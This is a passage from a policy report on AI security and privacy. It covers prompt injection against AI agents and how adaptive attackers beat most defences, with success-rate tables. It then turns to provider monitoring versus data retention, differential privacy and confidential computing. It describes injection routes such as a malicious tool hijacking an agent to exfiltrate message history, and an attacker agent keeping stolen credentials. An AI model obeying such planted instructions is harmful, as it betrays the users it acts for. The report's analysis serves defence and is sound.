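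Public disclosure can also help. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared American states before and after they required companies to tell people about data breaches. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The effect is modest, but the laws required companies only to notify people, not to adopt any particular control.

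### What opponents fear

Regulators can fix a flawed security rule without making it voluntary, as the Transportation Security Administration did with pipelines. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the agency ordered pipeline companies to adopt specific measures. Many of these didn't suit industrial equipment, which gives some support to opponents' frequent objection that mandatory rules turn security into paperwork. A year later, the agency replaced much of the order with required outcomes and let companies propose how to reach them. AI rules should probably begin with outcomes, because a list of required tests would be out of date within months.

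Conflicting rules are a bigger problem, because staff could easily spend the first day of an attack preparing reports. One incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). For example, a listed power company might have to report to NERC's information centre within an hour, CISA within 72 hours and investors within four business days. A frontier developer would also have to report to California within 15 days and New York within 72 hours.

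In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says that "a lot of attention" went into fitting CIRCIA's final rule to existing requirements. A single form that went to every agency would remove most of the duplicate reporting. Abolishing the reporting duties would also end the duplication, but people outside a company might then never learn that it was attacked.

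Reports and inspection records can help attackers if they leak. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans, although CISA found no evidence that they took any. CIRCIA shields reports from public-records requests, and SB 53 lets developers remove sensitive details from what they publish, but neither provision prevents theft from a regulator's network. Inspectors could reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive evidence at the company and taking away only their conclusions.

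Small companies worry that they will have to hire lawyers before engineers. Legislators have mostly accepted this point. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and Europe's July amendment simplifies paperwork for small and medium-sized firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Exemptions also carry risk, because a small vendor's product can run a large pump. A rule for infrastructure should therefore depend on what the AI controls as well as on who sells it.

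Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint. A rule that requires them to keep weights secret would prohibit them from publishing their models, and a recall order would be useless once thousands of people have copies. Inspection therefore has to happen before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish. A small research group could wait months for an inspector, while a large company with a closed model could release first and fix problems later.

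## Whether AI agents can resist hostile instructions

Finding out whether an AI agent will obey a stranger's instructions is harder than reading a log to see who opened a model's weights, because the instructions can arrive in an ordinary email and nobody can list every way to phrase them. People who trust ordinary controls and people who would design for failure tend to disagree about whether models can learn to ignore hostile text. If models can, an agent is one more program to secure. If they can't, anyone who gets text in front of an agent may be able to use whatever the agent can use.

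### Why a model has no firm boundary

Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with a placeholder and send the visitor's text separately. The database never interprets that text as part of the command, whatever the visitor types. If someone types a command into the author box on a library's website, the database simply searches for an author with that name.

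Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. *AutoPI* (2026) describes an agent's input as a system prompt, a user's message and data, such as retrieved documents and tool results. The model should follow the system prompt and the user's message, but not instructions in the data. However, the application joins all three into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to take account of them, but only this training stops a sentence in the data from changing what the model does next.

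The data may also contain instructions that the agent should follow. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, lists tickets, logs and runbooks among the places where attackers can hide instructions. But a runbook is a list of instructions, and an engineer who asks an agent to restart a server "according to the runbook" wants the agent to follow them. An agent that never obeyed documents couldn't do this job, so it has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose.

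In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads programmers to expect the same fix to work. The comparison, which Vassilev and colleagues had made for NIST, does describe the flaw well.

### Defences that work on the text

Developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user, and the user above anything in a document. They give the model tasks that contain planted instructions and reward it for ignoring those instructions and finishing the user's task. Applications can help by clearly labelling outside text. Microsoft calls its version "spotlighting", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Both methods make an attack less likely to work, but the model can still follow a planted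 instruction.

Filters are separate programs that look for planted instructions before the model acts on them. A list of forbidden phrases is almost useless against rephrased instructions, so newer filters are trained models. Anthropic runs probes that inspect tool results and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models in 41,824 simulated attacks, found that filters designed to catch harmful chat messages did poorly against instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings.

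A more unusual check, MELON, runs the agent twice. According to *CoDeL* (2026), the second run hides the user's request, and the system compares the agent's actions in the two runs. If the agent tries to send the same payment in both, the instruction to pay probably came from a document it read. The drawback is the extra computation.

### Defences that limit the agent

The other defences assume that some hostile text will get through. The simplest is to restrict the agent's tools and permissions with ordinary software. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute regard instructions in a prompt as suggestions. They recommend default-deny, which refuses any action that nobody has explicitly allowed.

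David C recommends a stricter rule, taken from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A bank's agent reading a customer's message could look up that customer's balance, but not anyone else's. While reading an email from an unknown outsider, it could access almost nothing.

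Human confirmation of an agent's actions depends on the person's attention, and it can fail even when the person is careful. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs, in which a malicious tool changed how an agent used a messaging tool that the user had already approved. The agent appeared to send an ordinary message while it sent the user's message history to a stranger. A confirmation screen protects people only if it shows what will happen, including where the data will go.

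The most thorough designs keep untrusted text from the model that decides what to do. Suppose a bank clerk asks an agent to pay an emailed invoice if it matches the purchase order. One model receives only the clerk's request and writes a fixed plan to read the invoice's amount, compare it with the order, and, if they match, pay the account the bank has on file. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount as a number. Ordinary software carries out the plan.

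Hostile text in the email can make the second model return the wrong number, but it can't add a step or change the account. If the wrong number doesn't match the order, the bank pays nothing. An attacker could still get a false invoice paid if it matches a real order, but the money would go to the genuine supplier.

David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major papers on such designs, published in 2025. The same year, 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft published a collection of design patterns, which Willison calls an excellent addition to the literature. Microsoft has developed FIDES, which tracks the source of information as it moves through an agent and is meant to block prompt injection with fixed rules.

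These designs give up some usefulness. An agent with a fixed plan can't respond to anything unexpected in the email, such as a supplier's genuine request to split the payment. It also can't do a job like "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the emails are supposed to determine the plan, even though many people buy agents for that kind of work.

### Attackers who adapt

Researchers used to test defences with a fixed list of attacks. These tests measure how well a defence handles known attacks, but a real attacker who fails will try something else.

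In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers to adapt the attacks to each defence. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences had trained the model to ignore planted instructions, but the attackers often got past them by making their text look as if it came from the system. The researchers concluded that these defences offered "no meaningful security" against attackers who adapt. They were more hopeful about training in which the attacks keep improving along with the model, because that had produced some real robustness in image recognition.

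*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences, including prompt changes, filters and system-wide restrictions. Five stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. When the attacks adapted, all of these five began to fail except Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against explicit permission rules. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so newer models might do better with the same defences, but the permission rules don't depend on how good the model is.

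This result partly supports both sides. Least privilege, a decades-old control, held up against adaptive attacks, as supporters of ordinary standards would expect. But input checking, an equally standard control, mostly failed, so an organisation that relies on it should prepare for the agent to be taken over.

*INFUSE* found that greater capability did not by itself make models robust, and that models rarely refused a planted instruction openly. Stronger warnings in the prompt were the best single defence it tested, though their effect on the agents' usefulness varied between models. Such warnings take little effort to add and are worth adding, but adaptive attackers have repeatedly beaten this kind of defence.

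### What developers report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan with 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models in public competitions. A single attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0%. The 15-attempt success rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and 24% to 53% against most others.

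Scores on such a benchmark quickly become outdated. Another Claude model, Opus 5, scored 2.0% after 15 attempts when it came out, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figure in the September card was 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added. Other testing conditions had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

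Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. It makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. In 2026 Gray Swan made a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning on.

| Claude model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
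|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9% on the same 40 scenarios because the attacker had improved. Anyone who bought the model based on the first figure would have badly underestimated the risk from a determined attacker. The probes helped a great deal, but even with them, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

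Anthropic considers this test much easier for attackers than real life, since they can practise on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may expose them. This is a fair point about a company's private systems, but it is weaker for widely sold products, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it.

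The successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 result were all on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers requests that a separate filter flags as possible hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter redirected about 64% of requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may therefore be much more robust than the table suggests, although the filter may also have removed the most dangerous attacks before they reached it. Customers get the combined system, and in this case the filter, a safeguard against misuse, made that system easier to hijack.

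Results for browsers are better. Anthropic tried attacks in 110 web environments, ten times each, and 2.6% succeeded against Fable 5.1 without special safeguards. None succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. But the red-teamers had developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well auto mode would resist attacks adapted to it.

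Later in September, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the new model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test the company ran. Other developers publish less. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* notes that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Buyers therefore can't compare the two companies' models on equal terms, and the company that tests more rigorously may look worse.

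### The arithmetic of repetition

A low success rate can still lead to frequent failures if an agent reads enough hostile text. Suppose one hostile document in a hundred succeeds, independently of the others. The chance that an agent resists 200 of them is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one takes it over is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

With a success rate of one in a thousand, the chance is still about 18%.

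Most documents aren't hostile. SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point detected indirect prompt injection in nearly 1% of the prompts it observed in May 2026, about five times the rate in March. Such counts can include false alarms and researchers' own tests. But if the rate were 1%, an agent that read 20,000 documents would encounter 200 hostile ones, and a busy customer-service agent could read that many documents in a few weeks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for these attacks. The number of attempts could therefore rise quickly.

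Attempts are often not independent, and the dependence can run in either direction. If 200 emails contain the same trick, a model that resists the first will probably resist the rest. In the extreme case, the trick always works on 1% of agents and never on the others. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance that a particular agent is ever fooled is also 1%, however many copies it reads. The Shade results show a milder version of this effect. With probes on, 2.05% of the older attacker's attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. If each attempt had independently had that chance, the attacker would have succeeded within 200 attempts in about 98% of the scenarios. It succeeded in only 18 of the 40, because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

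An attacker who learns from each failure raises the risk, since the 200th attempt is then better than the first. An agent with a memory may also save a hostile instruction in its notes and read it again in every later task, so one successful attack can do lasting damage. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes poisoned memory among four attacks that research teams demonstrated within ten days in July 2026. Like utilities that share a model, companies with similar agents may all be vulnerable to the same trick at once.

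### Solved or contained?

David C thinks prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may "never be totally mitigated". He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. He also advises them to watch for failed commands, which may come from an attacker who is still practising, and to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

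OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Ariel Fogel of OWASP called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Anthropic says preventing it remains one of its highest priorities. The Decoder's more optimistic headline is based on Opus 5's record in browsers, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with Anthropic's own software. The same model's coding results show that its browser record is weak evidence of how it would perform in other settings.

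A model could resist most attacks even if it has no boundary between instructions and data. Bank clerks have no such boundary either, yet most of them ignore a letter telling them to empty the vault. A model could in principle become so reliable that the remaining risk hardly mattered. But an attacker can make 10,000 private attempts on an exact copy of the model, which a swindler can't do with a clerk.

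Current evidence favours containment. Adaptive attackers have beaten most defences that depend on the model's judgement, while the best result came from rules outside the model.

A bank can accept some risk of a hostile message taking over its AI agent if the agent can do little damage. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 customer messages a day, one in 1,000 is hostile, and one in 1,000 hostile messages succeeds. The bank then has about a 31% chance of at least one takeover in a year. If the agent can only issue refunds of up to $50, the bank can afford the loss. If it can transfer any amount to any account, the same risk is intolerable. The bank also can't pass the problem to its supplier. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026), Mick McNeil, who runs the vendor Deliverance AI, says that no vendor can "honestly promise to catch every injection".

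Even one successful hijacking of an AI agent may be unacceptable in a plant. An agent that reads suppliers' advisories and fault reports should not be able to open a breaker on its own, and its proposals should have to pass the hard limits that the plant would want anyway in case the AI failed. The agent could still draft work orders, search manuals and compare sensor histories. These uses carry some risk, since a hijacked agent can give bad advice, but staff would have a chance to notice.

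A convincing case that models can resist hostile instructions would need a test that nobody has yet passed. The developer would have to publish the defence in full, give skilled outsiders months to adapt to it, and offer a large reward for breaking it. The agent would also have to keep doing its job, since it could resist attacks in documents by ignoring every document. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success. Real attempts aren't independent, so the variety of attackers would matter more than the number of attempts. The defence would then have to work on the next few models too.

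Designs that separate untrusted text from an agent's decisions could settle a narrower question sooner, namely whether such text can trigger specific actions. Ordinary software enforces the rules in these designs, so engineers may be able to prove that no email can make an agent pay a new account or open a breaker. Such a proof would be enough for a bank or plant to allow some actions and forbid others, but it would not show that the agent's summary of the email is true.

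## Whether providers can monitor use and keep data private

Strict permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, but somebody still has to notice the hijacking. The company that runs the model is well placed to do this because it sees the traffic of thousands of customers. To monitor that traffic, its software must read what customers send and perhaps store it for weeks. Hospitals, banks and government agencies would prefer that nobody outside read their data and that the provider delete it immediately.

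### The best case for each side

A provider can check each request as it arrives and then discard it. This catches someone who asks outright for malware, but a careful attacker divides the work among several requests. The attacker might ask how a certain login page handles errors, then ask for a script that tries a list of passwords, and later ask for help sorting a spreadsheet of names. A legitimate security tester might send any of these, so the provider would have to see them together to recognize an attack.

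Anthropic gave this reason for requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models from 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps altering a forbidden request, often hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. A provider also can't distinguish a thief using a bank's stolen key from the bank itself unless it knows how the bank normally behaves. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

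Customers argue that nobody can leak, steal or subpoena data that no longer exists. If a hospital sends 1,000 patient records a day to a model, a 30-day log holds 30,000 of them. A provider that keeps such logs for thousands of customers is an attractive target for spies, so the customers' privacy depends partly on the provider's security.

Regulated companies have practical objections too. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets another vendor store its data may have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts. Many also have rules limiting who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and these rules don't permit the provider's reviewers to see them.

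Customers have the stronger case on the harm from a leak, which is easy to describe and has happened often. The providers' case depends on how many attacks they would catch with stored data but miss with instant checks. Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that such attacks exist, and they are surely right, but a few examples don't show how many more attacks providers would catch by keeping logs for a month.

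### What the terms promise

Consumers and businesses get very different terms. The table uses OpenAI's and Google's consumer terms from late 2025 and the business terms from November 2026.

| | Consumer chatbot | Business access through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains on chats if the user allows it, and may then keep them for up to five years without identifying details; otherwise removes deleted chats within 30 days | No training without permission; normally deletes data within 30 days; zero retention by agreement, with restrictions for the strongest models |
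| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user opts out; removes deleted chats within 30 days | No training unless the customer opts in; keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days; zero retention for approved customers |
| Google | Trains on chats while the activity setting is on; keeps them for 18 months by default, and those seen by human reviewers for up to three years | No training without permission; may keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days; different rules for frontier models and for customers with negotiated contracts |

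The biggest recent change for consumers was at Anthropic, which hadn't normally trained on their chats. In August 2025 it began asking them to choose whether to allow this, with training allowed by default. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a personal account may therefore have agreed to five years of storage by clicking past a notice, even though the hospital's own contract forbids any training.

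"Zero retention" has many exceptions. OpenAI excludes several services from it, including file storage, batch processing and hosted agents. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's provider handles the data under its own retention rules. OpenAI also scans images for child sexual abuse and retains suspect ones for manual review, whatever the contract says, because the law requires it to report such material. Google's customers have to take specific steps in several areas to get zero retention, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. A hospital's lawyers could easily sign a zero-retention agreement while its programmers build on a service that the agreement doesn't cover.

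Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists zero retention and readiness for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, as separate arrangements, each covering its own set of features, so a hospital that has one doesn't necessarily have the other.

Promises about data location also have limits. OpenAI can store a business's content in any of ten regions, but it runs models locally only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A Canadian hospital can store its records in Canada and still have them processed in another country. Account details and usage statistics may leave the region in any case. OpenAI charges 10% extra for regional service on eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

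Providers usually word their promises about staff access most carefully. Under Anthropic's June rule, nobody at the company can read a business's stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in certain cases, such as when automated systems raise a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. All three companies also make exceptions for legal demands, which no customer contract can override.

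### How "zero" changed in 2026

Anthropic's June rule applied on every platform, so a bank that used Claude through Amazon or Google had to accept it too. On 19 August OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) describes it as a way to compete with Anthropic. Less than two weeks later Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November.

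In both systems, the customer stores its prompts and the model's answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. The provider's software reads a rolling window of this traffic and looks for patterns. If it finds one, it issues an alert that contains no prompts or answers, and no employee of the provider needs to read them.

The data still exists for weeks, but the customer holds it. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information, and says that the burden of investigation has moved to the customer. A court can still demand the logs, but it would now have to ask the customer for them.

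The provider's software still reads everything. A promise that no employee can see a record is weaker than a promise that no system can, because employees write the software and can change it. A bank may accept this, since it already trusts the provider's software to answer its questions. The Claude Gov arrangement, in which Anthropic does not see even the risk scores, suggests that an intelligence agency may still refuse.

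The systems differ in who acts on an alert. Anthropic's alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate. This suits a large bank that wants to catch a rogue employee or a hijacked agent. It works badly if the customer itself is misusing the model, or is a small hospital with nobody free to investigate. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer may then choose to reveal its data as part of an appeal.

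Appeals could be common because serious misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers and attackers hijack ten of their accounts in a month. A good detector catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 100 customers. Only 9 of the roughly 109 flagged accounts, about 8%, were hijacked. A reviewer who could read the traffic might clear most of the others in minutes. If no reviewer can read it, the provider must wait for customers to investigate or risk cutting off an innocent customer, such as a hospital.

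Google uses the term "zero data retention" (ZDR) most loosely. Google Cloud may log prompts and answers for its designated frontier models for up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment but not under the customer's encryption keys. It exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review and calls the result "ZDR-aligned". So far this covers one model, a version of Gemini 4 with fewer restrictions on hacking. Google looks for patterns using "anonymized shingles". In computing, shingles are short overlapping runs of words, which software often converts into codes to spot near-copies without keeping the text. The codes hide unusual sentences well, but anyone who can guess a phrase can compute its code and check for a match.

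Providers can change all these promises. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs that no person reads, or let staff read what its filters flag where it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its terms. Its *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the minimum for Mythos and Fable models, but eligible customers can temporarily use Fable with zero retention until they move to the new system. This concession would be strange if monitoring across requests were indispensable. Anthropic may think that vetted customers pose little risk, or it may have accepted a gap in its defences to keep them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* adds that the June rule still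 applies to non-enterprise subscribers, who have less bargaining power.

### What models remember

A provider that deletes its logs can still keep their data in a model it trained on them. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict the training text better, and text that appears many times can end up stored in them almost word for word.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much of well-known novels four commercial models would reproduce. In August and September 2025, they gave each model the opening of a novel, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 stopped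 after the first chapter, having reproduced 4.0%.

Extraction recovered 10% or less of most of the other books. Harry Potter is an extreme case because people quote it widely online, and a model is much less likely to reproduce a discharge letter that appears once in its training data. Later models may also behave differently. Still, a model's refusal to recite a text is weak evidence that its weights don't contain it, since a simple jailbreak got nearly all of Harry Potter out of Claude.

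Testers can also overestimate leaks. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that they should compare the result with similar text that the model never saw. Any medical model might write "return to the clinic if symptoms get worse", so a match with a real patient's letter would not show that the model had memorized it. A match on an invented name and a random 12-digit number would be much stronger evidence.

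The simplest protection is to keep sensitive data out of training, as the business terms promise. A hospital can also remove identifying details before it sends data. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small model that marks names, addresses, account numbers and five other kinds of sensitive text so that software can mask them. Masking helps with ordinary records, but a note about the only person in a small town with a rare disease identifies that person even with the name removed.

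### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy, which adds noise so that no one record can change a result very much, also works for training a model. The original inequality is too strict for most training methods, so researchers normally add a second quantity, δ. With M now standing for the training process, and D and D′ still differing in one record, the guarantee becomes

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

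The new term δ allows for cases in which the limit set by ε fails, and it has to be tiny. A program that picks one of n patients at random and publishes their whole record satisfies the formula with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it violates one patient's privacy every time it runs. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore gives the usual rule that δ should be much smaller than 1/n.

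To train a model this way, software works out how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total before updating the model. This keeps any single example from having much influence on the model. Handling examples one by one takes more memory and time than ordinary training, and the noise makes the model worse.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how much worse a model trained with differential privacy can perform. On standard tests, it performs about as well as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, according to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026). Google trained the one-billion-parameter model from the start with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and found no detectable memorisation in it.

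VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 770 words, rather than to each person, so it weakens when a patient's details appear in several sequences. At ε = 2, one sequence can change the probability of a given training result by a factor of about 7.4. For ten sequences, the effective ε can rise to 20 and the factor to about 485 million.

Private training can also make a model less accurate. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on the same topics, and checked each claim. On AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary training and 31.6% after private training with ε = 8, which is already a loose privacy guarantee. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so it seems to have learned almost nothing useful about the topics from private training at that setting. The privately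 trained models made up false facts as well as leaving out rare ones, which would be a problem in a discharge summary.

Some of these drawbacks may be avoidable. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that private training protects against someone who holds the model's weights, while customers see only its answers. A model behind an API doesn't need such a strong defence unless someone steals the weights, so developers that doubt their weight security have more reason to use private training. But differential privacy doesn't help with the conflict over monitoring, because it hides individual records and a safety team is looking for a particular attacker.

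### Confidential computing and summaries

Confidential computing, which developers use to protect weights from thieves, can also protect customers' data from the provider. The customer's software checks the chip's signed statement, then encrypts the request so that only the chip's protected area can read it. The model runs inside that area, where the provider's staff can't read the data even though the provider owns the computer. Apple has used a related design since 2024 to run AI features on its servers, and it publishes the software so that outsiders can inspect it.

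A safety filter could run in the same protected area and release only a short alert. Tetali, an engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such designs give stronger, more auditable guarantees than a policy can.

A filter that works as intended would reveal very little. With eight categories and four levels of severity, there are 32 possible alerts, so each one carries at most five bits of information. But a filter designed to leak data could encode it in those alerts. An American social security number contains about 30 bits, so six alerts could spell one out. Customers therefore need to know what the filter's code does, and to check it again after every update. However, publishing the filter also helps attackers practise against it. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

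The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the provider's technicians have.

Summaries let a provider study how people use a model without reading individual conversations. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and another model names the groups. The system drops groups that contain too few people, and analysts see only the remaining groups. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy when tested on artificial conversations whose topics were known.

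This works well for measuring how many people ask for medical advice, for example. It is much less useful against a single skilled attacker, because the system drops small groups of conversations and the attacker's would form one. Anthropic's safety staff have used Clio to find networks of accounts producing spam, but to act on such a finding they must trace a group of conversations back to its accounts, which gives up part of the privacy.

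### Where promises have failed

Stanford researchers led by Jennifer King examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2025. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. The study covered only the written policies, so it couldn't show whether the companies followed them.

A court order can override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright, and on 13 May 2025 a judge told the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, including people who had deleted their chats. OpenAI objected, but the duty to keep new chats lasted until 26 September. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and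 a district judge upheld that in January 2026. The preservation order did not affect OpenAI's zero-retention customers, because the company had no logs of their chats to preserve. This is the best evidence so far that zero-retention contracts protect customers, and it is also a reason to worry about any monitoring system that would require providers to keep logs again.

Other failures came from poor design. In March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats, and it may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. In the summer of 2025 thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google searches. The users had ticked a box that made them discoverable, though many probably didn't understand what it meant. OpenAI later removed the option. That August, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed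 more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok, because its share button created public pages without a warning. Few of the people affected had zero-retention contracts, which wouldn't have prevented the users' own mistakes anyway.

A provider's suppliers can leak data too. In November 2025 an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, copied the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers. The intruder got no prompts or keys, but the stolen details could help someone send those customers convincing fake emails. A customer who had studied only OpenAI's own controls wouldn't have seen this risk.

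Regulators have had mixed success. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the block about a month later, after OpenAI added an age check and a way to object to training. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for not reporting the March 2023 breach to it. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, so the block changed more than the fine did. In Germany, a court in Cologne refused in May 2025 to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, but its decision doesn't cover private chats. American regulators are still making inquiries, and the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas cover privacy policies as well as safety.

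### Evidence that could settle the question

Providers could test whether customer-held monitoring catches as much misuse as ordinary retention. With customers' consent, a red team would plant realistic misuse campaigns in their traffic, spread over several weeks and accounts. The provider would run the same traffic through instant checks alone, customer-held monitoring, and 30-day logs with human reviewers. If instant checks caught nearly everything, customers would be right to refuse any storage. If only the human reviewers caught most of the campaigns, customer-held monitoring would reduce safety in exchange for privacy.

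Sixty independent campaigns could be enough for such a test. If the private system caught all of them, testers could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of similar campaigns, because a system with a lower catch rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 60 (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). False alarms would matter as much as detections, since a hospital that gets ten useless alerts a week will stop reading them.

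Auditors could test privacy separately by planting records of made-up patients, with unique names and numbers, in a customer's traffic. They would then search for those records in the provider's logs, alerts and backups and in its suppliers' systems, and later try to extract them from new models. Finding even one where it shouldn't be would prove a leak, though finding none wouldn't rule one out. Auditors would also need to inspect the monitoring software after each update and confirm that the version they read is the one that runs.

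## How developers' written commitments score in outside reviews

Few outsiders can plant test records in a developer's systems or read its monitoring software. Most reviewers see only the documents the developer publishes, so they score those against a standard. A utility choosing a supplier may have little other evidence.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

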